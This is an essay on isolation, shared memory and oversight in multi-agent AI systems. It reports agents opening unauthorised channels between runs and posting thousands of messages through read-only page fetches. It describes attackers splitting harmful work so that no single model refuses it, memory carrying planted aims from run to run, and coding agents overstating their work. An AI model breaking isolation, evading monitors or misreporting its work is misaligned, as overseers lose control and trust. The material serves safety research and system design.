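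A single oversight can connect everyone. Among n runs there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so one shared service that 20,000 runs can both alter and read connects nearly 200 million pairs. An agent that sets up a channel also does it for all the others. If each run independently has a chance p of doing so, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 1 in 10,000 and n = 20,000, this is about 86%. An agent that stays isolated 99.99% of the time is therefore not reliable enough for a test on the scale of OpenAI's.

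Such a small probability is also hard to establish by watching agents at work. If 300 trial runs pass without an unauthorised message, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence), or 200 in 20,000 runs. Showing that the rate is below one in 20,000 would take about 60,000 clean runs. Testers can learn more by attacking the environment. For example, they could place a random string in one run and give a capable model a strong incentive to get it into another.

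A trial of isolation needs to give agents the same reasons to break out that they would have in use. Most of the tasks on OpenAI's board were ones that no model had solved, and agents that reasoned for a very long time drove the incident. A trial with short, solvable tasks would probably have gone well but shown very little about whether isolation holds under those conditions. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that a group can lack the safety properties of its members and have dangerous abilities that none of them has alone, so a trial also needs to run large numbers of agents.

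A successful trial also stops being good evidence once the model, its tools or a shared service changes, because any such change can open a route that wasn't there during testing. OpenAI's repairs in early July dealt with the routes that agents had already used, but the agents found others within two days.

### Components without tools

These incidents are much weaker evidence about components that can't act on anything outside their context window. OpenAI's agents could run commands, some of them for days, and they shared a service that stored what they wrote. The agents on the wiki had at least a tool for reading the web. A node in HCH, or a single call in the default version of a recursive language model, may have as much reason to seek help with an impossible question as OpenAI's agents did, but it has no place to leave messages for other nodes or calls.

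Ought's argument about hidden state therefore still holds for components of this kind. A Claude Code subagent that can run commands in a shared folder is closer to OpenAI's agents. It usually has a solvable task and far less time, so it has less motive and opportunity to break isolation, but the shared folder still makes it possible.

The agents in the July incident had an easier way to cooperate, so the incident is no evidence of how often components without tools influence one another through their answers, or how often copies make the same choice without contact. The designer also has to confirm that a component has no tools. OpenAI's web agents were meant only to read, but they published 17,000 messages using just their permission to fetch pages.

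## Does isolation make the work easier to check?

Ought's argument about hidden state is also the main reason to expect isolated work to be easier to check. A person or model checking the work can read everything one component passes to another if the components have no tools and share no files.

Isolation also lets the overseer test each step separately. Suppose the subagent with Arden's records reports 11 late deliveries. The overseer can give the same brief and records to a fresh run and compare the counts. The overseer can also remove one item, such as a flattering letter from Arden, and see whether the count changes. Testing the letter's effect is much harder in a long shared conversation, because later messages may repeat the letter or respond to it.

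Isolation exposes more of the work when each component is small. A worker in Ought's tree took a single action, so the written record left out only a few minutes of one person's thinking. An overseer who reads only a modern subagent's summary knows what the subagent told the lead agent, but not how it reached its answer.

### The 2023 experiment

Reading a model's reasoning is useful only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning it reflects how the model reached its answer. Studies in 2023 found that models often followed hints they never mentioned, or gave the same answer after researchers cut their reasoning short. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites research on the same problem in agents, whose plans and stated reasons for using a tool may be justifications after the fact.

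*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether separate contexts would help. It compared three ways of answering questions such as whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. In ordinary chain of thought, the model reasons step by step in one context and then answers. In the second method, it writes subquestions and answers them in turn, still in one context.

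The third method, factored decomposition, puts each subquestion to the model in a new context. The context for the subquestion about when The Shins formed, for example, doesn't include the original question. The model can revise its remaining subquestions as answers arrive. In a final run, the model gets the original question with all the subquestions and answers (1996 for The Shins, 2004 for Paramore) and chooses its answer.

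The researchers used a model related to Claude 1.3 and 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests. In one check of faithfulness, they planted a mistake in the model's reasoning, let it continue from there, and compared its final answer with the original. If the answer didn't change, the model had probably ignored its reasoning. In another check, the user suggested a wrong answer. The model's reasoning never mentioned the suggestion, so the reasoning was unfaithful whenever the suggestion influenced the answer.

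| Method | Correct answers | Answers that changed after a planted mistake | Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer, after seeing examples | 79.7% | Not applicable | 16.6 points |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

A third check measured how much of the reasoning the model needed to reach its final answer. Chain of thought scored 10.8, subquestions in one context 11.7, and subquestions in separate contexts 20.5, where a higher score means more faithful reasoning.

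The one-context method shows which gains come from isolation. Writing subquestions in one context produced most of the improvement on planted mistakes, but it barely changed the third score and made the model more susceptible to wrong suggestions. Those two measures improved only when each subquestion had its own context. Some susceptibility remained even then, probably because the final run still saw the user's suggestion. A different bias, in which the right answer to every worked example was "A", had little effect on any of the three methods.

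Accuracy was 4.2 points lower with separate contexts than with chain of thought, or about 50 more wrong answers in 1,200. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the rest of the problem, and repeated them when it got no useful answer. Relying on the written steps also makes a mistake in one of them more likely to reach the final answer.

### Later results

The loss of accuracy has since appeared in much stronger models. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,433 questions that each required several facts, without letting them look anything up. People had checked every set of subquestions, so a bad split couldn't explain a wrong answer. Asking isolated subquestions raised Qwen2.5-72B's score on one test from 31.7% to 61.0%. But it made the three strongest models, GPT-5.1 and two versions of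 Gemini 2.5, less accurate than asking the whole question directly in 16 of 18 comparisons.

Isolation still helped with checking those models. When the direct answer and the answer from isolated subquestions disagreed, the direct answer was often wrong, so disagreement gives an overseer a reason to look more closely. Agreement is less informative, since a model that assigns high confidence to a false claim may repeat it in both answers.

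Madhwal and colleagues didn't measure faithfulness, so their results don't show whether the 2023 gain survives in newer models. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026), a review of this research, argues that work on faithful chains of thought has covered single agents and not groups. Faithfulness is also hard to measure. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), the measured rate at which agents acted against their stated conclusions varied about tenfold depending on how the software extracted those conclusions from the text.

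### A lunch for people who live alone

Even if every step is faithful, the result can be wrong. Suppose a charity has a list of 1,000 older people, 300 of whom live alone. It plans a free lunch with 60 seats so that people who live alone can meet others. An orchestrator divides the work among four subagents.

The first compares ways of sending invitations. It finds that letters would cost £1,000 and email almost nothing, so the orchestrator chooses email. The second removes everyone without a working email address and reports that 620 people remain. The third writes a clear, friendly invitation, and the fourth gives the seats to the first 60 people who reply.

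An overseer who checks these steps one at a time will find nothing wrong. The prices are right, every email arrives and the room is full. But only 60 of the 300 people who live alone use email. If those 60 reply at the same rate as everyone else, they will take about six of the 60 seats (60 × 60/620).

The second subagent could detect that it was removing 240 people who lived alone, but its brief didn't say that the lunch was for them. The orchestrator had that information but received only the number 620. The third subagent was no better placed to detect a false premise. If the hall named in its brief had closed the month before, it would still have written a polished invitation to lunch there.

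*An Agentic Multi-Agent Architecture for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2026) describes a similar problem. Each of the system's six agents passed its output only to the next, so the agent writing recommendations couldn't look back at the intake profile from five steps earlier. The paper says that a shared record improved the reports more than any other change the team tried, although the team didn't run a controlled comparison.

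### Harm that no component can see

The same loss of purpose can hide harm. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (Wu and Gong, 2026) defines a "context-fragmented violation" as a series of actions that each look permissible to the agent taking them but together break a rule of the organisation. In the paper's example, an agent in a research department writes in an internal log that it has fixed a bug in the "Titan" module. A marketing agent reads the log and mentions the fix in an email to customers. Titan is the code name of a secret project, but only the research department has that information.

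Neither agent in this example means any harm, but people can deliberately exploit the same lack of context. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a group it calls GTG-1002 split harmful work into innocent-looking parts. A model that would refuse the whole project may have no reason to refuse one part. Keeping a subagent from knowing what its work is for therefore makes it harder for the subagent to object as well as to scheme.

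A more capable model can guess more from the same fragment, but only up to a point. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves that a component can always act correctly only if, for each view it might have, a single action is right in every situation consistent with that view. If k situations look identical to the component and each requires a different action, the highest chance of success it can guarantee is 1/k.

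Heng tested this with puzzles in which three teams change a shared setting, undo their changes and apply them again. A model that saw every event solved all 40 puzzles. With the last event hidden, it solved between 12 and 17 using longer reasoning, extra reviewers or majority votes, while guessing would solve about 13. Adding one sentence that stated the missing event brought the score back to 40. The puzzles give no basis for an informed guess, whereas real briefs usually contain clues, so the drop will often be smaller. A real component can sometimes also request the purpose of its work, but only if it detects that something may be missing.

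### What a wide overseer has to read

One reply is that each subagent can work from a small brief while an overseer sees the user's request, all the briefs and everything the subagents did. The overseer could then notice that the charity's list had lost most of the people who live alone.

This gives one overseer all the reading that was split among the subagents. In the earlier example of five subagents, that would be 300,000 tokens, which would take a person about 15 hours at 250 words a minute. Reading only the five summaries would take a little over 20 minutes, but the overseer would see nothing that the orchestrator hadn't already seen.

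A model can read the full record faster than a person, but it has the same trouble with long texts that led designers to use subagents. It also has a broader view than the subagents, so the earlier arguments about scheming apply more to it. A designer can withhold tools from it and give it different weights, but somebody still has to check its conclusions.

Full records make failures easier to diagnose. When users of Anthropic's Research system complained that agents missed obvious information, the engineers couldn't tell whether the cause was a poor query, a bad source or a broken tool until they recorded the runs in full. For routine monitoring, however, they protect users' privacy by looking at patterns in the agents' decisions rather than the contents of individual conversations. Users may therefore not accept an overseer that sees everything.

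A model may not find the fault in a run even when it has the whole record. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failed runs by groups of agents and asked models to find the agent and step responsible. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, but no method found the exact step more than 14.2% of the time.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. The best model found the responsible step in 52% of short runs, which averaged nine steps, and 39% of longer ones, which averaged 29. Both scores are well above guessing, but the percentages suggest test sets of only 63 short runs and 28 long ones. The models were also told that every run had failed, while someone overseeing live work must first notice that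 something is wrong. But an overseer can stop a bad result without identifying the earliest mistake.

Some of the weakness may come from models failing to report faults they have detected. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small open models. For a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, the classifier found the faulty step in 48% of short runs, while the model named it in at most 14%. They also improved the models' own answers by strengthening the link between the parts that locate the fault and the parts that write the answer. They haven't shown that this works for the large models a company would probably use as overseers.

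### Errors spread over many steps

Checking each step separately means reading less at a time, but it can miss small errors that add up to a large one. Suppose ten subagents each multiply the previous estimate by a factor that is 3% too high, and the checker ignores errors below 5%. Every step passes, but the final estimate is 34% too high, since 1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34. If the errors were independent and as likely to be low as high, the final estimate would usually be within about 10% of the correct value. Copies of one model tend to make errors in the same direction, so their errors are less likely to cancel.

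In Heng's example, one agent converts a beam's length from metres to millimetres, a second converts it to inches, and a third converts it back to metres. If the second agent divides by 25 instead of 25.4, one metre becomes 40 inches and then 1.016 metres. 40 inches looks plausible, and the mistake becomes obvious only to someone who compares the original length with the final one.

Rules about totals cause the same difficulty. Heng gave a team of three agents a shared limit of 20 commands. Every command had a good reason, but the team used about three times the limit and exceeded it in all five runs. When the agents were shown the running total, they still exceeded the limit in four runs out of five, even though one agent was responsible for planning and another for checking. A program that counted the commands and refused the 21st kept the team within the limit. Five runs is a small sample,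 but the program would block the 21st command in any run.

This program receives everything relevant to its one rule and almost nothing else, so checking across all the work doesn't always require reading all of it. The charity could likewise have counted the guests who lived alone before sending confirmations. For agents that change files or databases over many turns, Anthropic recommends judging the final state, with checkpoints for complex work, because agents can reach the same result by different valid routes. But the designer has to know in advance which total or result to check. A count of guests also wouldn't reveal that a subagent had uploaded the charity's list to an outside website to clean up the data.

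People who judge one step at a time have trouble with missing evidence as well as misleading quotations. Ought examined nine false claims about film reviews that its judges had accepted, and found that the judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them.

### What a report leaves out

Most overseers will start with the subagents' reports, which are often wrong about the work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with records of what the agents had done. It found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%), and three or more in 57.

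These reports went to developers, so the rate may differ for subagents reporting to an orchestrator. If the rate were the same and errors were independent, at least one of five reports would contain such a claim about 90% of the time (1 − 0.628⁵). Some of the claims would be trivial, though, such as a wrong count of items on a to-do list.

Few of the agents had invented their work outright. Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them, and 69% of these overstated what the work had achieved. One agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong place. An orchestrator that asked about the tests would have received a truthful and reassuring answer. The developer found out only by looking at the intended destination. Users needed another four messages on average to deal with such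 a problem.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion but is less useful for estimating frequency. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counts 679 user complaints about agents that misreported their own actions, 10.3% of the total. Because users rarely complain about accurate reports, that share doesn't measure how often agents misreport. In Shapira, Wendler and colleagues' *Agents of Chaos*, 20 researchers tried to make agents with persistent memory misbehave. One agent said it had reset an email account to delete a secret, but it had disabled its own email program without properly checking that the secret was gone.

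An overseer with the full record can catch many false claims. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the records and a checklist based on the kinds of errors they had found. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When given only a one-line request to look for such claims, the same model caught 60%. The researchers wrote both the checklist and the answers they scored it against, so an outside test might give lower figures.

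This method checks only the claims in a report, so it can't flag a fact the report leaves out. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) gives the example of a summariser that drops a critical warning. The report on Brook that left out the cancelled February orders contained only true claims, so the checker would have approved it.

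## How much memory and context should a designer give back?

The subagent with Brook's records might have mentioned the cancelled February orders if its brief had included the manufacturer's question about why deliveries were late. One sentence of context can prevent some omissions, so a designer doesn't have to choose between complete isolation and one shared conversation. Intermediate designs give a component more to read or another place to write. This helps the pieces of work fit together, but it also gives errors, unwanted aims and hidden messages another way to spread.

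### Passing summaries forward

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels. The books averaged more than 100,000 words, but the models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so a program cut each book into about 200 passages of about 600 tokens. The model summarised each passage, then combined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, repeating this until one summary covered the book. The method resembles Christiano's trees of small tasks, and he helped manage the team.

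A passage from the middle of a novel lacks the earlier text that introduced the characters, so the software put earlier summaries from the same level of the tree in front of each passage, as many as would fit. The passage took 600 tokens and the answer up to 128, which left about 1,300. That is enough for ten summaries, covering 6,000 tokens of the book, or for about two passages of the original text. In an early test, the summaries helped the model predict what human summarisers would write. Adding the original text of earlier passages worked less well because the context window was too small.

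Readers then rated summaries of 40 popular books from 2020, which the models hadn't seen in training. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, as did some human summaries, but human summaries scored much higher on average. The model's summaries often read like lists of events. Readers complained most that the model confused characters and attributed one person's actions to another. It also handled flashbacks badly.

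In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". If the software passes that summary forward, the model may read the following scenes as the story of an engagement. Mistakes also accumulated up the tree, and summaries of whole books scored lower than any of the smaller tasks. The paper also notes that the method could lose a theme spread thinly over a book, such as slowly growing resentment, because each sign of it might seem too minor for a chapter summary.

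Longer summaries preserve more, but only up to a point. *TeamGym* (2026) tested groups in which each agent had different information and the group had to make a joint decision. Average success rose from 55.3% to 78.6% when the message limit increased from 32 to 128 tokens, and didn't rise further at 256.

### Stating the purpose

Wu and colleagues also tried adding a question about the book to each step, asking the model to answer it or, if it couldn't, to pass on anything relevant. Of 100 trees, 29 produced a correct answer, compared with 10 when the model wrote ordinary summaries. The test was small, the researchers judged the answers themselves, and they had to rerun the whole tree for each question. Still, a detail is more likely to survive several rounds of summarising if each component is given the purpose of the work.

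Telling a component that its count will decide a contract also reveals which errors would change the outcome, and a scheming component needs that information. An honest one may settle doubtful cases in favor of the answer the user seems to want. The designer can limit this second problem by stating the question without the hoped-for answer. Separate contexts had a similar effect in the 2023 experiment on faithful reasoning, where they kept a user's wrong suggestion away from the subquestions.

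### Shared documents and references

A read-only document gives every component the same definitions and rules. In Yan's Flappy Bird example, a page of agreed colours and pixel sizes might have made the bird match the background. Claude Code's instruction files work this way, and Anthropic lets a company's IT department install one for the whole organisation.

Subagents can't leave messages for each other in a read-only document, but an error in it reaches all of them. Copies of one model will probably also misread an ambiguous rule in the same way. Anthropic faced a related risk when it built a system in which one agent plans an application and another writes the code. An engineer told the planner to leave out detailed technical choices, because a wrong one would spread through everything built on it. If an orchestrator revises the shared document after each report, one subagent's report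 can influence what the others read, which makes the document an indirect channel between them.

References that a component may open on request take up less of the window. AI Engineer (2026), which runs conferences for developers, describes a version called "progressive disclosure". The model first sees a short description of a set of instructions, loads the full text when needed, and then opens supporting files. This restores detail that a summary would lose, but only if the component detects that something is missing. A model that treats "her hand in marriage" as enough has no reason to open the rest of the chapter. An opened file may also contain a persuasive letter or a hidden instruction. Read access can also allow writing, as it did for the agents that posted on DSEwiki using only page requests.

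### Notes for a fresh successor

When a job outlasts one context window, a new agent can continue from notes. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured how much the notes help. They interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 programming tasks, froze the files, and started a successor from them with one of four kinds of information about the earlier work. The table gives the share of tasks that passed the official tests and the median number of steps, counting both model actions and tool results.

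| Successor | Files only | Full record | Free-form summary | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4%, 99 steps | 52.5%, 41 steps | 51.4%, 53 steps | 50.8%, 55 steps |
| Gemma | 42.5%, 49 steps | 49.2%, 21 steps | 44.2%, 33 steps | 43.6%, 39 steps |
| Devstral | 34.3%, 175 steps | 49.2%, 73 steps | 43.6%, 123 steps | 44.8%, 125 steps |

Notes saved successors a lot of work but, except with Devstral, helped them solve few additional tasks. The success rates also overstate how often successors completed unfinished work, because at 61 of the 181 points the code was already correct and the successor only had to avoid breaking it. At the 110 points where the successor still had to finish the task, successors with only the files succeeded 13.6 to 23.6% of the time, and the best kind of handoff raised this to between 23.6 and 28.2%.

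The gains in success for Qwen and Devstral were larger than average when the first agent had already seen a test fail and tried a repair. The files show the repair but not what failed or why the agent chose that repair. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) suggests testing the notes by starting a clean session with nothing else and asking the agent to name the completed work, the open issues and the next thing to test. If it can't, the notes are missing a section. *ESAA-Conversational* (2026) keeps the full record, but has a new agent begin with short files on the current state, decisions and tasks and open only selected parts of the log.

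A successor may rely too heavily on its predecessor's notes and continue with a wrong theory. With Gemma, notes slightly lowered the success rate on unfinished tasks. KC and Budathoki had told successors to treat the notes as historical evidence and verify them, but this didn't entirely remove the problem. Notes can also carry an aim from one run to the next, as Das and colleagues showed with automatically loaded memory. Fixed fields for changed files, test results and remaining doubts make an unexpected instruction easier to spot, although somebody could still hide one in a comments field.

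### Memory that expires and memory that stays

A shared memory store that lasts only until the task ends lets subagents coordinate during the task and avoid repeating searches or trying the same dead end. A channel that one person would call unsanctioned can be an ordinary feature of another design. *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) lists indirect communication through shared memory among the common ways for agents to share context.

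Expiry works only if the information is gone. *Always-On Agents* warns that information from a deleted record can survive in a summary made earlier. The survey found that, among 435 works, research focused more on storing and retrieving information than on correcting or removing it.

A memory store that lasts beyond the task can hold preferences and lessons for months, which makes later runs more consistent with earlier ones. It can also hold outdated facts and the aims that Redwood Research expects to spread through memory. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that if an agent saves untrusted text from a web page, an attack that would have affected one run can also affect later ones.

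Such a store is easier to supervise if it consists of ordinary text files. Anthropic says that with its memory tool, the model only requests changes, and the developer's application carries them out in storage the developer controls. The application can therefore refuse a change or ask a person to approve it. Anthropic advises developers to strip out sensitive information, delete files that haven't been opened for a long time, limit file sizes, and block requests for files outside the memory directory. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* separates instructions that people write from notes that the model writes for itself. A designer can build on this separation by treating the model's notes as evidence but never as permission to act.

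Reading the notes isn't enough to tell whether they are true. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) checks a proposed memory against the history that produced it. The method looks first at the passages cited for the memory and then at more of the earlier history, so it can distinguish a false memory from a true one with poor citations. An older memory doesn't count as independent support if both came from the same history. Otherwise an agent could write down a mistake twice and appear to have confirmed it. A true memory can still do harm, as the notes about users' habits did in Dabas and colleagues' experiment.

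Redwood Research suggests keeping several independent memory banks, deleting memories periodically, and monitoring with a copy of the model that can't access the shared memory. An aim that spreads through the memory won't reach this monitor, but the monitor may miss a bad action because it lacks the same background. Redwood Research also recommends watching for entries that runs refer to unusually often, and warns that text that looks harmless to people may still convey an aim to a model.

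### A literature review with eight subagents

Suppose a city council wants to know whether free school breakfasts improve attendance. An orchestrator has eight subagents to review the research, and a search produces 120 relevant papers.

| Subagent | What it sees | What it may write | What the system deletes at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | The question and the rules for including a paper | A list of papers, with reasons for each exclusion | Search results and its working notes |
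| Five readers | The question, a read-only page of definitions, and 24 papers each | One row of fixed fields for each paper, with page numbers, and queries about the definitions | Their context windows and working notes |
| Checker | The question, the definitions and 24 papers drawn from all five batches, but not the readers' rows | Its own rows for those papers | Its context window and working notes |
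| Writer | The question, the rows and answered queries, with the papers available on request | The draft review | Earlier drafts and its working notes |

The readers know that the council is asking about attendance, but not that the mayor has already promised the breakfasts. They don't see each other's results either. A reader who learns that the first 50 papers found a benefit may interpret an unclear paper as showing one too, which would make the five batches weaker evidence than they appear. Only the searcher needs the web. The others get the papers as read-only files, so they can influence anyone else only through the rows and the queries.

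The definitions are worth sharing because studies measure attendance differently. One may count a pupil who arrives at eleven as present and another as absent. A reader that finds such a case sends a query. The orchestrator proposes a change to the definitions, a person approves it, and fresh subagents read the affected papers again. This takes longer than letting readers edit the page, but a reader that has misunderstood one paper can't change the rule for the other 119.

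Isolation makes it easy to count a trial twice. Researchers often publish several papers about one trial, and two readers may each get one. Suppose there are nine trials of equal size. One found a gain of ten school days a year and the other eight found none, so the average gain is 10/9, or 1.1 days. If the successful trial appears twice, the average becomes 20/10, or 2 days, even though neither reader made a mistake in its own batch. The fixed fields should include the trial's registration number, place and dates, so that a program can look for matches without showing the readers each other's findings.

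The final review, rows, exclusions and approved definitions remain after the job. The operators can keep transcripts where no agent can read them, in case somebody later disputes a figure. A new review should start with the old definitions only if a person has decided they still apply.

### The same system in a shared codebase

Now suppose the council asks the eight subagents to update its attendance software. One changes a function to return attendance as a fraction, such as 0.95, instead of a percentage. Another adds a warning for every pupil whose attendance is below 90. Each change works with the old code, but together they produce a warning for every child in the city.

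Edits to a program can affect one another, unlike rows in a literature review, so the subagents need the current version of every function they use and the decisions others have made since the job began. The safest division is probably Yan's, with one agent writing and the other seven searching, testing or reviewing. If two agents must write, the designer can give each its own copy of the code and a read-only description of the shared functions to work from, and let a single agent merge the changes after running the tests.

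Deletion also becomes harder, because the system can remove temporary files, abandoned branches and access passwords but has to keep the code, its comments and the commit messages. Later agents will read all of these, so the repository is a persistent memory even if the designer has turned off every memory feature. A reviewer should check whether a new comment or instruction file describes the code correctly, and also how a later agent might act on it. The handoff notes should record failed attempts too, because the finished code won't show them.

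### Measuring the choice

KC and Budathoki's method is a good model for comparing levels of shared context, because they held the starting files and the successor model fixed and changed only the information about the earlier work. For the literature review, a designer could run the same questions with the bare brief, then add the purpose, the definitions, summaries of other readers' findings, and finally all the readers' notes, and compare the results with those of a single agent that has access to everything. Some questions need to depend on facts from two batches, or sharing will look less useful than it is.

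The runs also need equal token budgets, and shared context uses up part of the budget. If K agents work for T rounds with B tokens in all, and agent k spends Cₖ of them on instructions and repeated context, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates what is left for reasoning, per agent and round, as

(B − ΣCₖ) / (K × T).

Suppose eight agents share 1.6 million tokens in one round, or 200,000 each. If a 5,000-token document stays in each agent's window for 20 calls to the model, each agent uses 100,000 tokens, half its budget, to read it. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) counts a message twice, once for the agent that writes it and once for the agent that reads it, which is too low if the reader makes many calls. Tran and Kiela equalised only thinking tokens, so reading the document would not count towards the budget. It makes sense to compare systems both at equal thinking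 tokens, to see whether the shared material helps at all, and at equal total tokens, to see whether it helps enough to justify the tokens used to read it.

To measure success, Anthropic had a model score its Research system's reports for factual accuracy, citations, completeness, source quality and tool use. It started with about 20 queries because early changes had large effects. Detecting small effects takes many more. With free-form summaries, Qwen solved 16 tasks that it failed with the files alone, and failed seven that it solved with the files alone. Even with 181 matched runs, that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.093).

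The designer should score inconsistency separately, since a review can reach the right conclusion with contradictory tables. One measure is the rate of disagreement in the checker's rows. If the checker has 24 papers with six fields each, 18 disagreements among the 144 entries would give a rate of 12.5%. The designer should also count trials that appear twice and terms that change meaning between sections.

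A third set of runs tests whether information spreads. The designer plants something in one reader's papers and looks for it in the other components' context windows, files and answers. An invented place name shows whether information can get through at all. A false but believable finding shows whether other readers become more likely to report the same thing, and an instruction to record every result as positive shows whether they obey it. The name may reach the writer through a reader's row, since the writer is supposed to receive those, but it counts as a leak if it turns up with another reader, or in the next review after the system has supposedly deleted everything.

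The test also needs runs without the planted false finding, because copies of one model can make the same mistake independently. Suppose other readers overstate the benefit in 4 of 40 runs without the false finding and in 14 of 40 runs with it. The false finding then accounts for about 25 percentage points of the error rate. Searching for exact words would miss most of this effect, since a reader can adopt a conclusion without repeating the sentence it came from.

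The designer should keep these scores separate, because the same summary that raises success may also spread the false finding. The results also hold only for the model that produced them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish long jobs too early as it approached its own estimate of its context limit, so Anthropic's engineers cleared the context window and started a fresh agent with notes. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, and the engineers dropped the resets. *Scaling Managed Agents* uses this case to warn developers that assumptions about what a model can't do go out of date as models improve.
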